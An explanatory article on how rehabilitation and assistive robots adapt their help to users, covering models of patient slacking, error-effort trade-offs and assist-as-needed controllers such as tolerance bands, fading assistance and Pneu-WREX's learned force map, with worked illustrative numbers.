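# Inferred ability and fatigue versus stated preference in assistive and rehabilitation robots

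## What do assistive and rehabilitation robots adapt to?

Assistive and rehabilitation robots push, lift or carry for people whose movement has become weak, slow or impossible after injury, illness or ageing. Some strap to a limb, some hold the hand, and some work beside the body as an extra arm. Research on the extra arms goes back to the 1960s, according to *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. Work on MIT-MANUS, the earliest robot for training a patient's own limb, began later, in 1989, according to Reinkensmeyer (2026) in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*.

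Every assistive or rehabilitation robot needs a rule for how much help to give. A fixed amount suits few people for long, because weakness varies widely between users and changes in each user, both within an hour and over months. The controller, the software that sets the motor forces, therefore adjusts the help as it runs. It can base the adjustment on what the person manages to do, how hard they seem to be working, how tired they have become, or what they ask for. These four often imply different amounts of help, and which of them should count depends on what the robot is for.

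### Three users and three purposes

A woman who had a stroke eight months ago still has a weak right arm. Three times a week, a therapy robot holds her forearm while she reaches for targets on a screen. When her hand strays from the planned path, the robot pulls it back with a force that grows with the distance. The therapy is meant to restore function, so her reaches in the clinic matter only if she can later reach without the robot. Reinkensmeyer counts the patient's engagement and effort among the preconditions of recovery through practice. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) is more cautious, reporting that researchers think effort is essential but have not extensively verified any of the usual arguments for assisted exercise. If effort does matter, she gains almost nothing from a session in which the robot moves her passive arm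 to every target.

A man with a spinal cord injury can work the joystick of his power wheelchair but cannot lift a cup, so he uses a robotic arm mounted on the wheelchair. The robotic arm replaces the function he has lost, and using it is not expected to help his own arm recover. Steering it is slow because the joystick has two axes and the arm moves in many more directions, so he has to switch between control modes. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* describes the usual arrangement, in which one mode moves the hand in a plane, another raises it and turns the wrist, and further modes control wrist orientation and the gripper. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user who could take up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth, and an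 earlier measurement that put mode switching at 17.4% of task time. Software succeeds here if it removes most of this work and leaves him as much control over the arm as he wants.

The last user is an older woman who has begun to skip her walks because they tire her. Panizzolo, Bolgiani and colleagues (2019) note in *Reducing the energy cost of walking in older adults* that walking takes more energy for older adults, that they tend to avoid it, and that avoiding it contributes to declining health. She wears a hip exoskeleton to supplement her remaining ability to walk. It is a light frame whose motors or springs help swing her thighs in time with her steps.

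Reducing the user's effort can be the goal of an assistive robot but a problem in a rehabilitation robot. People with incomplete spinal cord injury used 60% less energy walking in a stiffly controlled gait-training robot than when therapists moved their legs by hand, and the 2009 review cites this as a warning that a robot could reduce recovery. In *Enhancing sit-to-stand transitions and walking efficiency in older adults*, nine people wearing a soft robotic suit designed to save energy used 13.6% less energy per metre with the assistance on.

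Supplementing a person's ability falls between restoring it and replacing it, because a walker who saves energy may walk farther or may let her legs do less. Exoskeletons can also serve as training equipment. In *Gait training using a robotic hip exoskeleton improves metabolic gait efficiency*, Martini, Crea and colleagues (2019) measured energy use both while people wore the device and after they had trained with it. Walking on a treadmill with the device took about 4% less oxygen than walking without it at the same speed. After four weeks of training with it, ten healthy older volunteers used about 27% less energy for treadmill walking, while ten others who had practised ordinary overground walking showed no significant change. Familiarity with the treadmill may account for part of the difference, and the groups were small. *Feasibility evaluation of a dual-mode ankle exoskeleton* tests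 a device that can either assist or resist the ankle. The resisting mode, combined with feedback on foot pressure, made older adults' calf muscles work harder during push-off.

The hardware alone, then, does not determine which purpose applies. The International Electrotechnical Commission takes a similar view in its safety standard for medical robots, which lists four purposes (rehabilitation, assessment, compensation and alleviation) and leaves it to the manufacturer to state which of them a robot serves (IEC, 2024). A controller that adapts to its user depends on that choice, because the purpose determines whether a drop in the user's effort is desirable.

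### Six quantities in one session

In this example, the woman at the therapy robot practises lifting and reaching for 45 minutes. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration. Forces are in newtons, and holding up a one-kilogram bag takes about ten.

| Term | Meaning | In her session (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The most force, torque or control a person can produce in a given task at a given time | 20 newtons of lift at the start, 15 at the end |
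| Effort | How much of that capability the person is using | 12 of 20 newtons (60%) at the start, 6 of 15 (40%) at the end |
| Fatigue | A temporary fall in capability, or a rise in how hard the task feels, caused by earlier activity | 5 newtons of lost capability; her rating of how hard the task feels climbs from 3 to 7 out of 10 |
| Stated preference | What a person says, selects or ranks when asked how the robot should behave | She asks for less help |
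| Revealed preference | What an observer infers a person wants from what the person does | She lifts less whenever the robot lifts more, so she appears to want more help |
| Therapeutic goal | The lasting change in function that a course of rehabilitation should produce | Putting a cup on a kitchen shelf, without the robot, three months after the course ends |

Her lifting force has halved, from 12 newtons to 6. If she had kept working at 60% of her capability, she would still have produced 9 newtons at the end, so half of the loss comes from lower capability and half from lower effort. The 6-newton reading alone doesn't show how much each contributed. This matters because lost capability is a reason to help more or let her rest, while lower effort may be a reason to help less.

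The word "fatigue" covers two things. *Fatigability and Motor Performance in Special and Clinical Populations* (Zijdewind, Hyngstrom and Hunter, 2021) follows a framework that distinguishes performance fatigability, a decline in an objective measure over time, from perceived fatigability, which concerns sensations that researchers measure by asking about them. A patient can feel worn out without losing strength, or lose strength before she notices.

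In her session, the patient's stated preference conflicts with the one her behaviour suggests, and neither is plainly the true one. She may ask for less help because she wants to regain the use of her arm, or because she thinks the therapist hopes she will. Her behaviour is also ambiguous. In experiments on how people tense opposing muscles together, Ganesh (2010) found that subjects tended to repeat a recent, suboptimal solution involuntarily, even after enough experience of the best one. Repeated behaviour may therefore reflect habit rather than what a person wants.

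Motivation also differs from preference, since a highly motivated patient might want a lot of help, in order to practise more, or almost none. Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, maps thirteen factors in robot therapy and defines motivation as an internal state that drives a patient towards functional recovery. The map has no separate factor for what the patient would like the robot to do.

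The exercise people prefer can also be the one that helps them recover more. The 2009 review describes a comparison between arm exercise with the limb's weight partly supported and traditional exercise on a table top. Participants strongly preferred the weight support, which also reduced impairment slightly more.

The therapeutic goal is the hardest of the six to observe during a session, since it would be reached months later and outside the clinic. Clinical scores are a partial substitute. Balasubramanian cites a meta-analysis of 90 randomised trials with about 2,500 participants, in which robot therapy for the arm improved the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, a standard score of impairment after stroke, by about 2 points. This small gain did not extend to the capacity to lift and carry objects, which is much closer to what the woman with the cup wants.

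### What sensors record and what software infers

Position is the easiest thing to measure. Sensors in the robot's joints record where the limb is, and the controller uses this to compute speed, smoothness and distance from the target. Force sensors at the handle or cuff record how hard the person and the robot push against each other. Many therapy robots act directly on these readings. The 2009 review describes robots that start assisting when elapsed time, tracking error, limb speed or the patient's force crosses a threshold.

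Electromyography (EMG) measures the person's own contribution more directly. Electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity of the muscles beneath, so a controller can respond to an attempt that produces hardly any movement. But the signal shifts with electrode placement, sweat and the activity of neighbouring muscles, and the review recommends recalibrating for every person and every session.

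Heart rate and breathing reflect the load on the whole body. Researchers estimate metabolic cost, the energy the body spends on an activity, from the oxygen a person takes in. Panizzolo and colleagues measured metabolic power this way, along with heart rate and ratings of perceived exertion. Such measures suit steady walking much better than a single reach, which ends before breathing has time to respond. Heart rate also rises with heat or nervousness.

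Robots can also adapt to a person's answers to questions, such as a rating of tiredness or a choice between two settings. Full questionnaires take too long for regular use, and Balasubramanian suggests a simple scale from 0 to 10 as a rough substitute when tracking motivation during therapy.

None of these readings is capability, effort or preference. Even the seemingly mechanical matter of how much the robot is helping requires an estimate of the person's share. Balasubramanian defines the amount of assistance as the size of the robot's force divided by the size of the combined force of person and robot:

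assistance = |robot force| / |person's force + robot force|

The ratio is 0 when the patient completes the movement alone and 1 when the patient contributes nothing. The robot's force is known from its motors, but the patient's force has to be estimated using a model of the arm and the machine. The model calculates the total force that must have caused the movement, so any error in the modelled weight or stiffness of the arm becomes an error in the estimate of the patient's contribution.

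Capability is even harder to determine, because people seldom show their maximum during ordinary practice. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* describes assist-as-needed control, which gives only the help a movement requires, as adapting to the patient's remaining motor capacity and current task performance. The robot can measure performance moment to moment, but it has to infer remaining capacity. It often does so from performance, which is reliable only if the patient is trying as hard as she can.

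### The trade between error and effort

Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues (2007), in *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, offer a simple model of why someone who wants to recover would lift less when a robot lifts more. When people adapt to new forces, their motor system behaves as if it were minimising a weighted sum of movement error and effort. The optimisation is "greedy" because it considers only the next attempt, not the ones after it. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes how the model computes the muscle force for the next attempt from the desired path and the error and muscle force on the last attempt.

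An invented example shows how help changes a patient's trade-off between error and effort. Suppose a reach needs 10 newtons of lift, and any shortfall is an error. The patient minimizes the total of two penalties, one for shortfall and one for effort. Each penalty grows with the square of the amount, and 1 newton of shortfall is as bad for her as 2 newtons of effort. Without the robot, her best choice is to lift with 8 newtons and fall 2 short. When the robot adds a steady 6 newtons, her best choice drops to 3.2 newtons and the shortfall shrinks to 0.8. Only 1.2 of the robot's 6 newtons improved the reach. The other 4.8 replaced force she had been producing herself, and by Balasubramanian's ratio the robot now supplies about 65% of the lift.

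Reinkensmeyer defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement error is small. The patient doesn't decide to slack and isn't necessarily lazy. The cost function has no term for recovery, so the benefit of a stronger arm next month doesn't affect the choice of the next lift.

The model's weights are a weak point. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, point out that researchers usually assume the sense of effort stays constant while the rewards change from task to task. Fatigue makes that assumption doubtful. If lifting feels harder after half an hour, the weight on effort has in effect increased, and the model predicts a smaller lift even if the arm has lost no strength.

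If the controller then treats her smaller lift as a wish for more help and raises its own share to 8 newtons, by the same arithmetic her lift drops to 1.6 newtons, which looks like a stronger wish. After a few more rounds, the robot is moving a passive arm. A similar drift towards automation might be welcome in the wheelchair-mounted arm, since the man at the joystick wants the cup and has no use for the exercise. For the older walker, whether the drift is welcome would depend on where she goes with the energy she saves.

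The central question about these machines is therefore whether a robot should give more help when a person behaves as if they want it. Refusing has drawbacks too. One stroke survivor, quoted in the 2009 review, asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" A patient who fails at every reach may stop trying, and the force she applies to the robot's handle then falls much as it does when a patient lets the machine take over.

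## Why do people let a helping robot do the work?

The error-and-effort model explains why a patient lifts less on the attempt after a robot starts to help. It also predicts that she may contribute nothing after dozens of attempts, depending on how the robot updates its force.

### The model, attempt by attempt

Suppose the woman at the therapy robot has to lift against a load F. On each attempt she supplies a force u and the robot supplies a force R. The error is whatever is still missing:

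e = F − u − R

Her motor system sets her next force from her last force and her last error:

u(next) = fH·u + gH·e

fH is her forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of her last force carries over to the next attempt. The gain gH sets how strongly she corrects a shortfall. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) uses the same kind of rule for people walking on a treadmill and measures the error as a difference in step height.

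Forgetting sounds like a fault of memory, but in this model it comes from the cost of effort. Suppose she expects the next attempt to leave her the same share of the load as the last one, which was u + e. She then picks the force v that minimises three penalties:

(u + e − v)² + λ·v² + μ·(v − u)²

The first penalty is for the expected shortfall, the second for effort, and the third for changing her effort abruptly. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* lists the same three ingredients. Setting the derivative to zero gives

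v = [(1 + μ)·u + e] / (1 + λ + μ)

This is the rule above, with fH = (1 + μ)/(1 + λ + μ) and gH = 1/(1 + λ + μ). If she puts no weight on saving effort, λ is 0 and fH is 1, so all of her force carries over. Any weight on saving effort, however small, brings fH below 1.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Let F be 10 newtons, fH 0.9 and gH 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 and μ = 3.5. Without a robot, she loses a tenth of her force from one attempt to the next and regains a fifth of the shortfall. She settles where the loss and the gain cancel:

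0.1·u = 0.2·e, so u = 2e

Since u and e must add up to 10, she lifts with 6.67 newtons and stays 3.33 short. (In the earlier example she lifted with 8 newtons, because effort had half the weight there.) She stops because she minds the effort of an extra newton more than the error it would remove, not because she lacks strength. She could produce 20 newtons at the start of her session.

Now let the robot learn from the same error:

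R(next) = fR·R + gR·e

With fR = 1, the robot keeps all the force it has built up and adds more whenever a shortfall remains, so its force can stop changing only when e is zero. Her rule then reduces to u = fH·u. Because fH is below 1, the only solution is u = 0, and the robot must carry the whole load, R = F. The size of gR affects how quickly the pair reaches these final forces but doesn't change them, as long as the gain is not so large that the forces oscillate out of control.

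The table follows her from the moment the robot joins in, with gR also set to 0.2. All values are illustrative and in newtons.

| Attempts with the robot | Her force | Robot's force | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5.86 | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 3.01 | 6.15 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 9.00 | 0.22 |
| Final state | 0 | 10 | 0 |

After five attempts the shortfall has almost halved, while her own force has dropped by only 12%. A therapist who watched only the error would think the patient was improving steadily throughout the session, even as she stopped lifting.

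The robot takes over the work because the person's force drops a little with every attempt, while the robot's does not. Each drop causes a small error, which the robot corrects by adding force that it then keeps. If the person also kept all her force from one attempt to the next (fH = 1), the two would settle at the first split of the load that removed the error, and she would keep doing her part.

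A patient who planned the whole session in advance with the same penalties would want to reach the same final state, because error and effort are both zero there and no outcome could have a lower penalty. Short-sightedness is therefore not to blame, although the word "greedy" may suggest it.

A robot whose force also decays (fR below 1) leaves part of the load to the patient. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* reports that Reinkensmeyer and colleagues similarly concluded from a model of load sharing that a robot needs a slacking mechanism much like the human one to assist only as needed.

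### How well the rule describes people

If people trade error against effort in the way the greedy model describes, the coefficients of their learning have to fall within a certain range. Emken and colleagues checked this with data from people walking in a force field, a pattern of pushes that a robot applies to the moving leg, and the coefficients did fall within that range. They then tested the model with repeated exposure to one field and with fields of different strengths, where such a simple equation might be expected to fit badly, and it still captured the pattern of errors.

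The treadmill work also measured the forgetting factor, fH. A light robot pushed each walker's lower leg upward during the swing phase, when the foot is off the ground, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. Walkers at first stepped too high, then brought their steps back towards normal. The average fH across ten unimpaired people was 0.76, so about a quarter of the learned muscle force disappeared from one step to the next when there was no error to replace it. This is faster forgetting than in the invented example. The standard deviation of fH was 0.21, and that of the gain was as large as its average, so the averages are a poor guide to how fast any one person would hand over work to a robot.

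These walkers were healthy and were learning to oppose a disturbance, which is different from a patient accepting help. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* calls the model's implications for recovery "largely speculative". However, the behaviour the model predicts does occur after stroke. In *Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, Wolbrecht and colleagues (2008) saw patients reduce their output when the arm robot Pneu-WREX could do the work for them.

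### Energy and muscle activity on the treadmill

Israel and colleagues (2006), in *Metabolic costs and muscle activity patterns during robotic- and therapist-assisted treadmill walking*, compared help from therapists with help from a robot in twelve people with incomplete spinal cord injury who could still walk. The therapists assisted by hand as needed, while the robot guided the legs and steadied the trunk. When using the robot, participants were told either to match its movements or to work as hard as they could. The researchers measured energy use and recorded EMG from the leg muscles.

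When the walkers matched the robot's movements, they used significantly less energy than with a therapist, and their hip flexors, the muscles that swing the thigh forward, were less active during swing. Hornby, Kinnaird and colleagues found a similar difference in energy use in a later study, *Kinematic, muscular, and metabolic responses during exoskeletal-, elliptical-, or therapist-assisted stepping*, which tested one type of robot that controls individual joints and another that controls the path of the foot. People with incomplete spinal cord injury consumed more oxygen with a therapist than with either robot, although the sample was small and their muscle activity was broadly similar in all conditions.

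Some of the energy people saved in the robot came from its support of the body rather than from slacking. Israel and colleagues found that even standing still, before people began to step, took less energy with the robot's support than without it. People walking with that support would therefore have saved some energy however hard they tried to swing their legs. The lower hip flexor activity is better evidence of slacking, because the robot could take over the work of swinging the leg. But slacking is defined by a gradual decline in effort, and a comparison between conditions cannot show whether people learned to do less in the robot or did less from the first step.

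When people were told to maximise their effort, the differences in energy use and hip flexor activity shrank but did not disappear. The calf muscles that point the foot downward also became more active during swing, when the foot has to clear the ground, so some of the extra effort went into muscles that the exercise was not meant to train.

### A recovery model fitted to stroke patients

Emken's rule describes adaptation within minutes, but rehabilitation takes weeks. Casadio and Sanguineti (2012), in *Learning, retention and slacking*, extended this kind of model to therapy and fitted it to the records of nine people with chronic stroke, who practised extending the arm with a robot's help over ten sessions. Earlier models of recovery had hand-tuned parameters, as *Computational neurorehabilitation* points out, and could not predict how an individual patient would recover.

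The model treats the speed of a movement as the sum of two parts, one from the patient's voluntary control and one from the robot's assistance. Nobody can observe the voluntary part directly, so the fitting procedure has to work it out from how speed changes over hundreds of attempts. From one attempt to the next it follows this rule, to which the full model adds a term for whether the patient could see:

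voluntary control (next) = A × voluntary control + B × reward + S × assistance

A is retention, the share of voluntary control that carries over to the next attempt. B is the rate of learning from a reward. The researchers defined the reward as the fraction of the distance to the target that the patient covered in the first part of the movement. S is slacking, and when it is negative, more force from the robot means less voluntary control on the next attempt.

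This model thus separates retention from slacking, so a patient may retain well and still slack, or forget quickly without reacting to the robot at all. Emken's rule uses a single forgetting factor for both. Under that rule, help lowers effort indirectly by keeping the error small, and forgetting then reduces the effort.

Estimated retention ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 per attempt. Without learning or assistance, a patient at 0.90 would lose half of her voluntary control in about seven attempts, and a patient at 0.99 in about 69. Retention also predicted how patients' Fugl-Meyer scores changed in the three months after therapy ended. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, by Casadio, Sanguineti and two colleagues, calls this predictive relationship the most important single finding.

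The evidence for slacking was weaker. The estimate of S was negative in six patients and positive in three, and only a few patients, the least impaired, had a statistically significant slacking effect. Balasubramanian cites the same study to support the claim that slacking harms recovery, because patients who slacked more had smaller gains in Fugl-Meyer scores. But the study had only nine patients, and their estimates of S were often too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so that correlation is weak evidence.

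Another result conflicts with Emken's rule, in which error makes people add force. Severely impaired patients recovered more when they performed better. If these patients learn from success, assistance could lower their voluntary control through S, but it could also raise it by letting them get closer to the target and so earn more reward. For someone who can hardly move the arm, the second effect could be larger. It is less clear whether the model also applies soon after a stroke. *Modelling the recovery of acute stroke survivors during adaptive robot-assisted training* (2014) describes an attempt to fit it to ten such patients over 18 sessions, but the work was still preliminary.

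### Is slacking a preference?

A robot that learns from behaviour could take all of this as a request. The patient has tried lifting with more force and with less, and she keeps moving towards less. By the usual standard of revealed preference, she wants to work less. The model also fits this reading, because λ is the amount of error she will accept to save a newton of effort, and economists describe a consumer's tastes with the same kind of trade-off.

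Israel and colleagues' findings on instructions give this reading some support. Patients worked harder in the robot when asked to, so at least part of the reduction in their energy use was avoidable. If they had been unable to work harder, their low energy use would not have been evidence of what they wanted. But the other instruction was to match the robot's movements, which a person can do by letting the robot move their legs. Their low effort may therefore have been a sensible interpretation of the task rather than a preference. A robot that inferred their preference under one instruction would have been wrong under the other.

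On the opposite view, the motor system slacks without the person deciding to. Reinkensmeyer defines slacking as automatic, but the evidence for that has to come from how people behave.

Some of the evidence comes from the healthy walkers. They had no reason to save their strength and were told to walk as consistently as possible without looking at their feet, yet they adapted to the upward push. When the push stopped without warning, they kept producing the opposing muscle force for a while, and this after-effect faded over repeated steps. Someone pushing the leg down deliberately could have stopped after the first odd step, so the adjustment appears to be at least partly outside deliberate control. Slacking may be too, because the same rule describes both forgetting and error correction. The after-effects show that people can keep producing a learned force after it stops being useful, but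 they do not show that patients are unaware of letting a robot take over.

The involuntary repetition that Ganesh reported further weakens the preference reading, because movements repeated out of habit do not reliably reveal even the costs that the motor system is supposed to minimise. *Motor adaptation as a process of reoptimization* (Izawa et al., 2008) argues that practice leads people to look for movements that maximise reward and minimise "implicit motor costs". An implicit cost can shape what a person does even if she would not mention it when asked what she wanted from therapy.

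Visual feedback might help to separate the two readings. If a patient decides to do less because she sees her hand reach the target anyway, removing vision should affect that decision. Casadio and Sanguineti's patients made some attempts without vision. This clearly affected the speed of those attempts in several patients, but in seven of the nine patients its estimated effect on voluntary control in the next attempt was close to zero. That fits a process that does not depend on watching the result, although the estimates are imprecise and people can feel where their arm is with their eyes closed.

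Researchers who work on slacking mostly treat it as something to influence. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) studied how distraction and sound affect effort during a robot-assisted tracking task. The participants were fourteen people with left-sided weakness after a stroke, five with right-sided weakness and fourteen without impairment. The choice of variables fits the view that slacking is automatic, since a distraction changes what a patient attends to but not what she wants from her therapy.

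The evidence suggests that the gradual decline in force is probably automatic, but that people have a good deal of voluntary control over how hard they work once they pay attention to it. A person can still be happy with an automatic process, as the man with the wheelchair-mounted arm might be. The stroke patient may well object, since she asked for less help.

Force, EMG and oxygen readings cannot show whether a patient has noticed that her effort has declined, or whether she would approve. A therapist could find out by telling her how much of the lifting the robot now does and asking whether she wants it to stay that way. If she says no, lifts harder for ten attempts and then gradually goes back to lifting less, a robot that treated this as a change of mind would be overruling her answer because of a forgetting factor.

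## How does assist-as-needed control keep the patient working?

In the worked example, the robot took over the lift because it never reduced the force it had added, while the patient lost a tenth of her force between attempts. Assist-as-needed controllers are meant to prevent this. They all add help when a movement goes wrong, and differ mainly in how they withdraw it.

### Help outside a tolerance band

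The simplest method is to set a band around the planned movement and turn off the robot's assistance inside it. The patient moves by herself until her hand leaves the band, and then the robot pushes it back. Other robots let the patient try first and finish the movement for her if she makes no progress for a set period.

A band can also unintentionally penalise slowness. If the robot compares the patient's hand with a target that moves on a schedule, a slow patient falls behind and gets pushed, even if she follows the path perfectly. *A Modular Time-Independent Path-Based Controller for Assist-as-Needed Rehabilitative Exoskeletons* avoids this with a force field that depends on where the limb is relative to the path, not on elapsed time. The same design serves both an arm and a leg exoskeleton.

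*Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* criticizes triggered help for splitting each reach into a part that the patient does and a part that the robot does. The robot usually does its part stiffly, so the patient's effort has little influence once the robot takes over. The trigger is also easy to exploit, because if the robot finishes every reach that stalls for two seconds, the patient can get to the target with the least effort by waiting.

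In the running example, the reach needs 10 newtons of lift, and the patient has a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a gain of 0.2. If the robot also has a gain of 0.2 and keeps all its force, but responds only to the part of a shortfall above 2 newtons, the patient and robot settle at 4 newtons each, with a shortfall of 2. This is much better than the robot taking over completely.

Now suppose she rests her arm for a while to talk to the therapist. The robot builds up to 8 newtons, enough to bring the shortfall of a passive arm down to 2. When she starts lifting again, the shortfall is inside the band, so the robot's force stays at 8 newtons and she settles at only 1.3. The band limits the help the robot adds but does not remove help she no longer needs.

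### Adjusting the exercise to the patient's performance

A second approach changes the exercise as the patient improves. Krebs, Palazzolo and colleagues (2003) proposed performance-based progressive therapy in *Rehabilitation Robotics*. The patient's speed, the elapsed time or her EMG triggers the robot's help. The controller then adjusts the robot's stiffness and the time allowed for a reach based on her performance.

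If a patient has, say, three seconds for each reach and keeps arriving early, the controller shortens the time to two and a half seconds and softens the spring that guides her hand, so she has to move faster with less support. If she then falls behind, it reverses the changes. According to Emken and colleagues, Kahn and colleagues (2004) used a related rule on another arm robot, adjusting the assisting force based on the difference between the patient's reaching speed and a normal one.

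This keeps the help from becoming permanent, since success makes the exercise harder. How well it counters slacking depends on what the score measures. If the score is based on reaching the target, a patient can score well on movements that the robot largely produced. If it is based on her own contribution, easing off lowers her score and makes the exercise easier. Krebs and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the algorithm's effectiveness. Therapists had noticed a significant reduction in arm tone, the tension in muscles at rest, but that is an early clinical impression and is little evidence about effort.

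### A robot whose help fades

Letting the robot's force fade deals with leftover help more directly. The robot's rule was

R(next) = fR·R + gR·e

With fR below 1, the robot loses part of its force after every attempt unless a shortfall replaces it. Its force stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

R = gR·e / (1 − fR)

For gR = 0.2 and fR = 0.9, this gives R = 2e. The patient's rule still gives u = 2e. The two forces and the shortfall must add up to 10 newtons, so the shortfall is 2 newtons, and she and the robot supply 4 newtons each. With fR = 0.5, the robot settles at 0.4e, and she does most of the lifting. The table compares the final states, with illustrative values in newtons.

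| Robot's forgetting factor | Her force | Robot's force | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 6.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the robot helps less, the patient works harder but also makes a larger error. Because she follows the rule u = 2e in every row, each extra newton she lifts comes with half a newton of extra shortfall, and no setting of fR or gR can improve on that. The robot also cannot get more effort from her than she would give without it. The reason to help is that without help she falls 3.3 newtons short, so her hand may never reach the shelf and she may give up. To get more effort for the same error, the therapist has to change her rule rather than the robot's, perhaps by telling her to work as hard as she can.

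Fading also reverses the effect of the rest break. While her arm is passive, the robot with fR = 0.9 raises its force to 6.7 newtons. Once she lifts again, its force declines, and she and the robot return to 4 newtons each.

### Why the robot must relax faster than the person

In their treadmill study, Emken and colleagues derived this kind of fading from a cost function. They looked for the robot force that would minimise two penalties on the next step:

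(step-height error)² + λR·(robot force)²

λR sets how much a unit of help costs compared with a unit of error. Minimising the sum requires a prediction of the next error, and so a model of how the walker will adapt. They used the same rule of forgetting and error correction that describes the patient in the example. The resulting controller has the same form as the person's own rule, and its forgetting factor is

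fR = fH / (1 + λR·K²)

K is the stiffness of the leg, the force needed to shift the step height by one centimetre. If the cost function penalises help at all, the denominator is greater than 1 and fR is smaller than fH, so the robot must relax faster than the person does. An fR above fH would be optimal only if λR were negative, which would mean that pushing lowered the robot's cost.

The researchers set λR to 0.1 after running simulations. Smaller values made the simulated robot respond so strongly to errors that it never reduced its help, and larger values allowed large errors. With the averages they had measured in people, an fH of 0.76 and a K of 3 newtons per centimetre, the formula gives an fR of 0.4, so the robot drops 60% of its force at every step unless an error restores some of it.

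Ten unimpaired people tested the controller. The upward push on the leg now served as a "virtual impairment", and the robot helped by cancelling part of it. Each person first adapted to the full push without help, then took 100 ordinary steps to undo that learning, then took 200 steps with the push and the help. Their first errors were significantly smaller with help. The help declined as they learned but never reached zero.

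Some help remained for two reasons. A controller that minimises both error and force keeps applying some force as long as any error remains. Step height also varies naturally from one step to the next, and the robot responded to this variation as if it were error.

Emken and colleagues solved this by weighting the errors. They multiplied each error by a number close to 0 for ordinary deviations, which rose smoothly to 1 for large ones. The band of acceptable error extended three standard deviations of the walker's own step height to either side of the target, or about 4 centimetres on average. Near the middle of the band the rule reduces to

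R(next) = fR·R

and the help dies away. Near the edges it returns briefly. The method thus combines a tolerance band with forgetting, so the robot can overlook small errors without holding on to old help.

With the weighting, the help faded to zero in all ten walkers. When the push stopped unexpectedly, their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after practice without help, which suggests they had learned to counter the whole push. The band is harder to apply to patients, because it was based on how the walkers stepped once they had adapted, and a patient may have no such steady performance to measure. If her movements vary widely, a band of three standard deviations could include almost every movement she makes.

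Four of the ten also walked with fR set to 0.9. After they had settled, they left most of the work to the robot, which was cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and their after-effects were significantly smaller.

This supports the prediction but does not show at what point a robot relaxes too slowly. The researchers chose 0.9 because it exceeded the average human forgetting factor, and individual walkers varied a lot around that average. In the 10-newton example, the robot's share keeps growing without a sudden change as fR passes fH, and the spread from 62% to 117% is compatible with that.

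In the treadmill study, the researchers created the impairment themselves, so they could write its exact size into the robot's control law, which no clinic can do. They acknowledge that help slows adaptation because people experience the full push only gradually. They suggest that amplifying errors may work better than reducing them when large errors are safe and do not discourage the learner.

### Mapping the missing force

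Helping an arm against gravity is harder, because a patient's weakness can change with the position of her hand. She may hold a cup easily near her waist but drop it at shoulder height.

A soft spring cannot deal with this on its own. The arm exoskeleton Pneu-WREX had an effective stiffness of 109 newtons per metre, and a relaxed arm needed about 40 newtons of lift, so the spring alone would leave the hand 37 centimetres too low. A spring stiff enough to prevent that would drag the arm along whatever the patient did. *Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* solves the problem by learning the missing force and adding it to a soft spring. In words, the control law is:

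robot force = learned help at this position − stiffness × position error − damping × velocity error

Wolbrecht, Chan, Le and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance*, give the same law in symbols. With x for the hand's position, xd for the desired position and v and vd for the matching velocities, it reads:

F = Y·a − KP·(x − xd) − KD·(v − vd)

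KP and KD are the stiffness and damping. Y·a is the learned assistance, where a is the list of numbers the controller learns and Y weights each one according to the hand's current position.

The controller stores the learned help on a grid that spans the robot's workspace. The grid has eight points from left to right, five from near to far and three from bottom to top, spaced 10 centimetres apart. Each of the 120 points has a Gaussian basis function, a smooth bump that is highest at that point and fades with distance. Each bump has a learned amplitude for each of the three directions of force, 360 in total. To calculate the help in each direction at any position, the controller multiplies the height of every bump there by its amplitude for that direction and adds up the results.

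This example uses invented numbers and covers only the upward force at two of these points, one directly above the other. Each bump has a height of 1 at its own point and 0.5 at its neighbour's, and the controller has learned amplitudes of 5 newtons for the lower point and 8 for the upper. The robot therefore lifts with 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5 newtons at the upper point and 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 newtons at the lower. The lifting force changes smoothly between the points.

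The amplitudes change all the time according to a second rule:

rate of change of a = −(1/τ)·Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹Y·a − Γ⁻¹Yᵀ·s

The last term corrects errors. In it, s combines the position and velocity errors, and Γ sets how fast the controller learns from them. If the hand hangs too low, this term raises the amplitudes of the bumps around the hand. The other term, forgetting, reduces the help at the hand's position by a fraction 1/τ every second, with the smallest possible change in the amplitudes.

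In the invented case, if 1/τ is 0.1, one second without error at the upper point lowers the help there by about 1.05 newtons. The upper amplitude drops by 0.84 and the lower one by 0.42. Amplitudes for distant parts of the workspace hardly change, so the patient will still get the help she needs there when she returns.

A higher rate 1/τ makes help fade faster, the opposite of a higher forgetting factor. At the pace of the experiments, a 30-centimetre reach lasted almost five seconds. At a rate of 0.1 per second, help would lose over a third of its force in that time if no error renewed it, equivalent to a forgetting factor of roughly 0.6 per reach.

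### Pneu-WREX with and without forgetting
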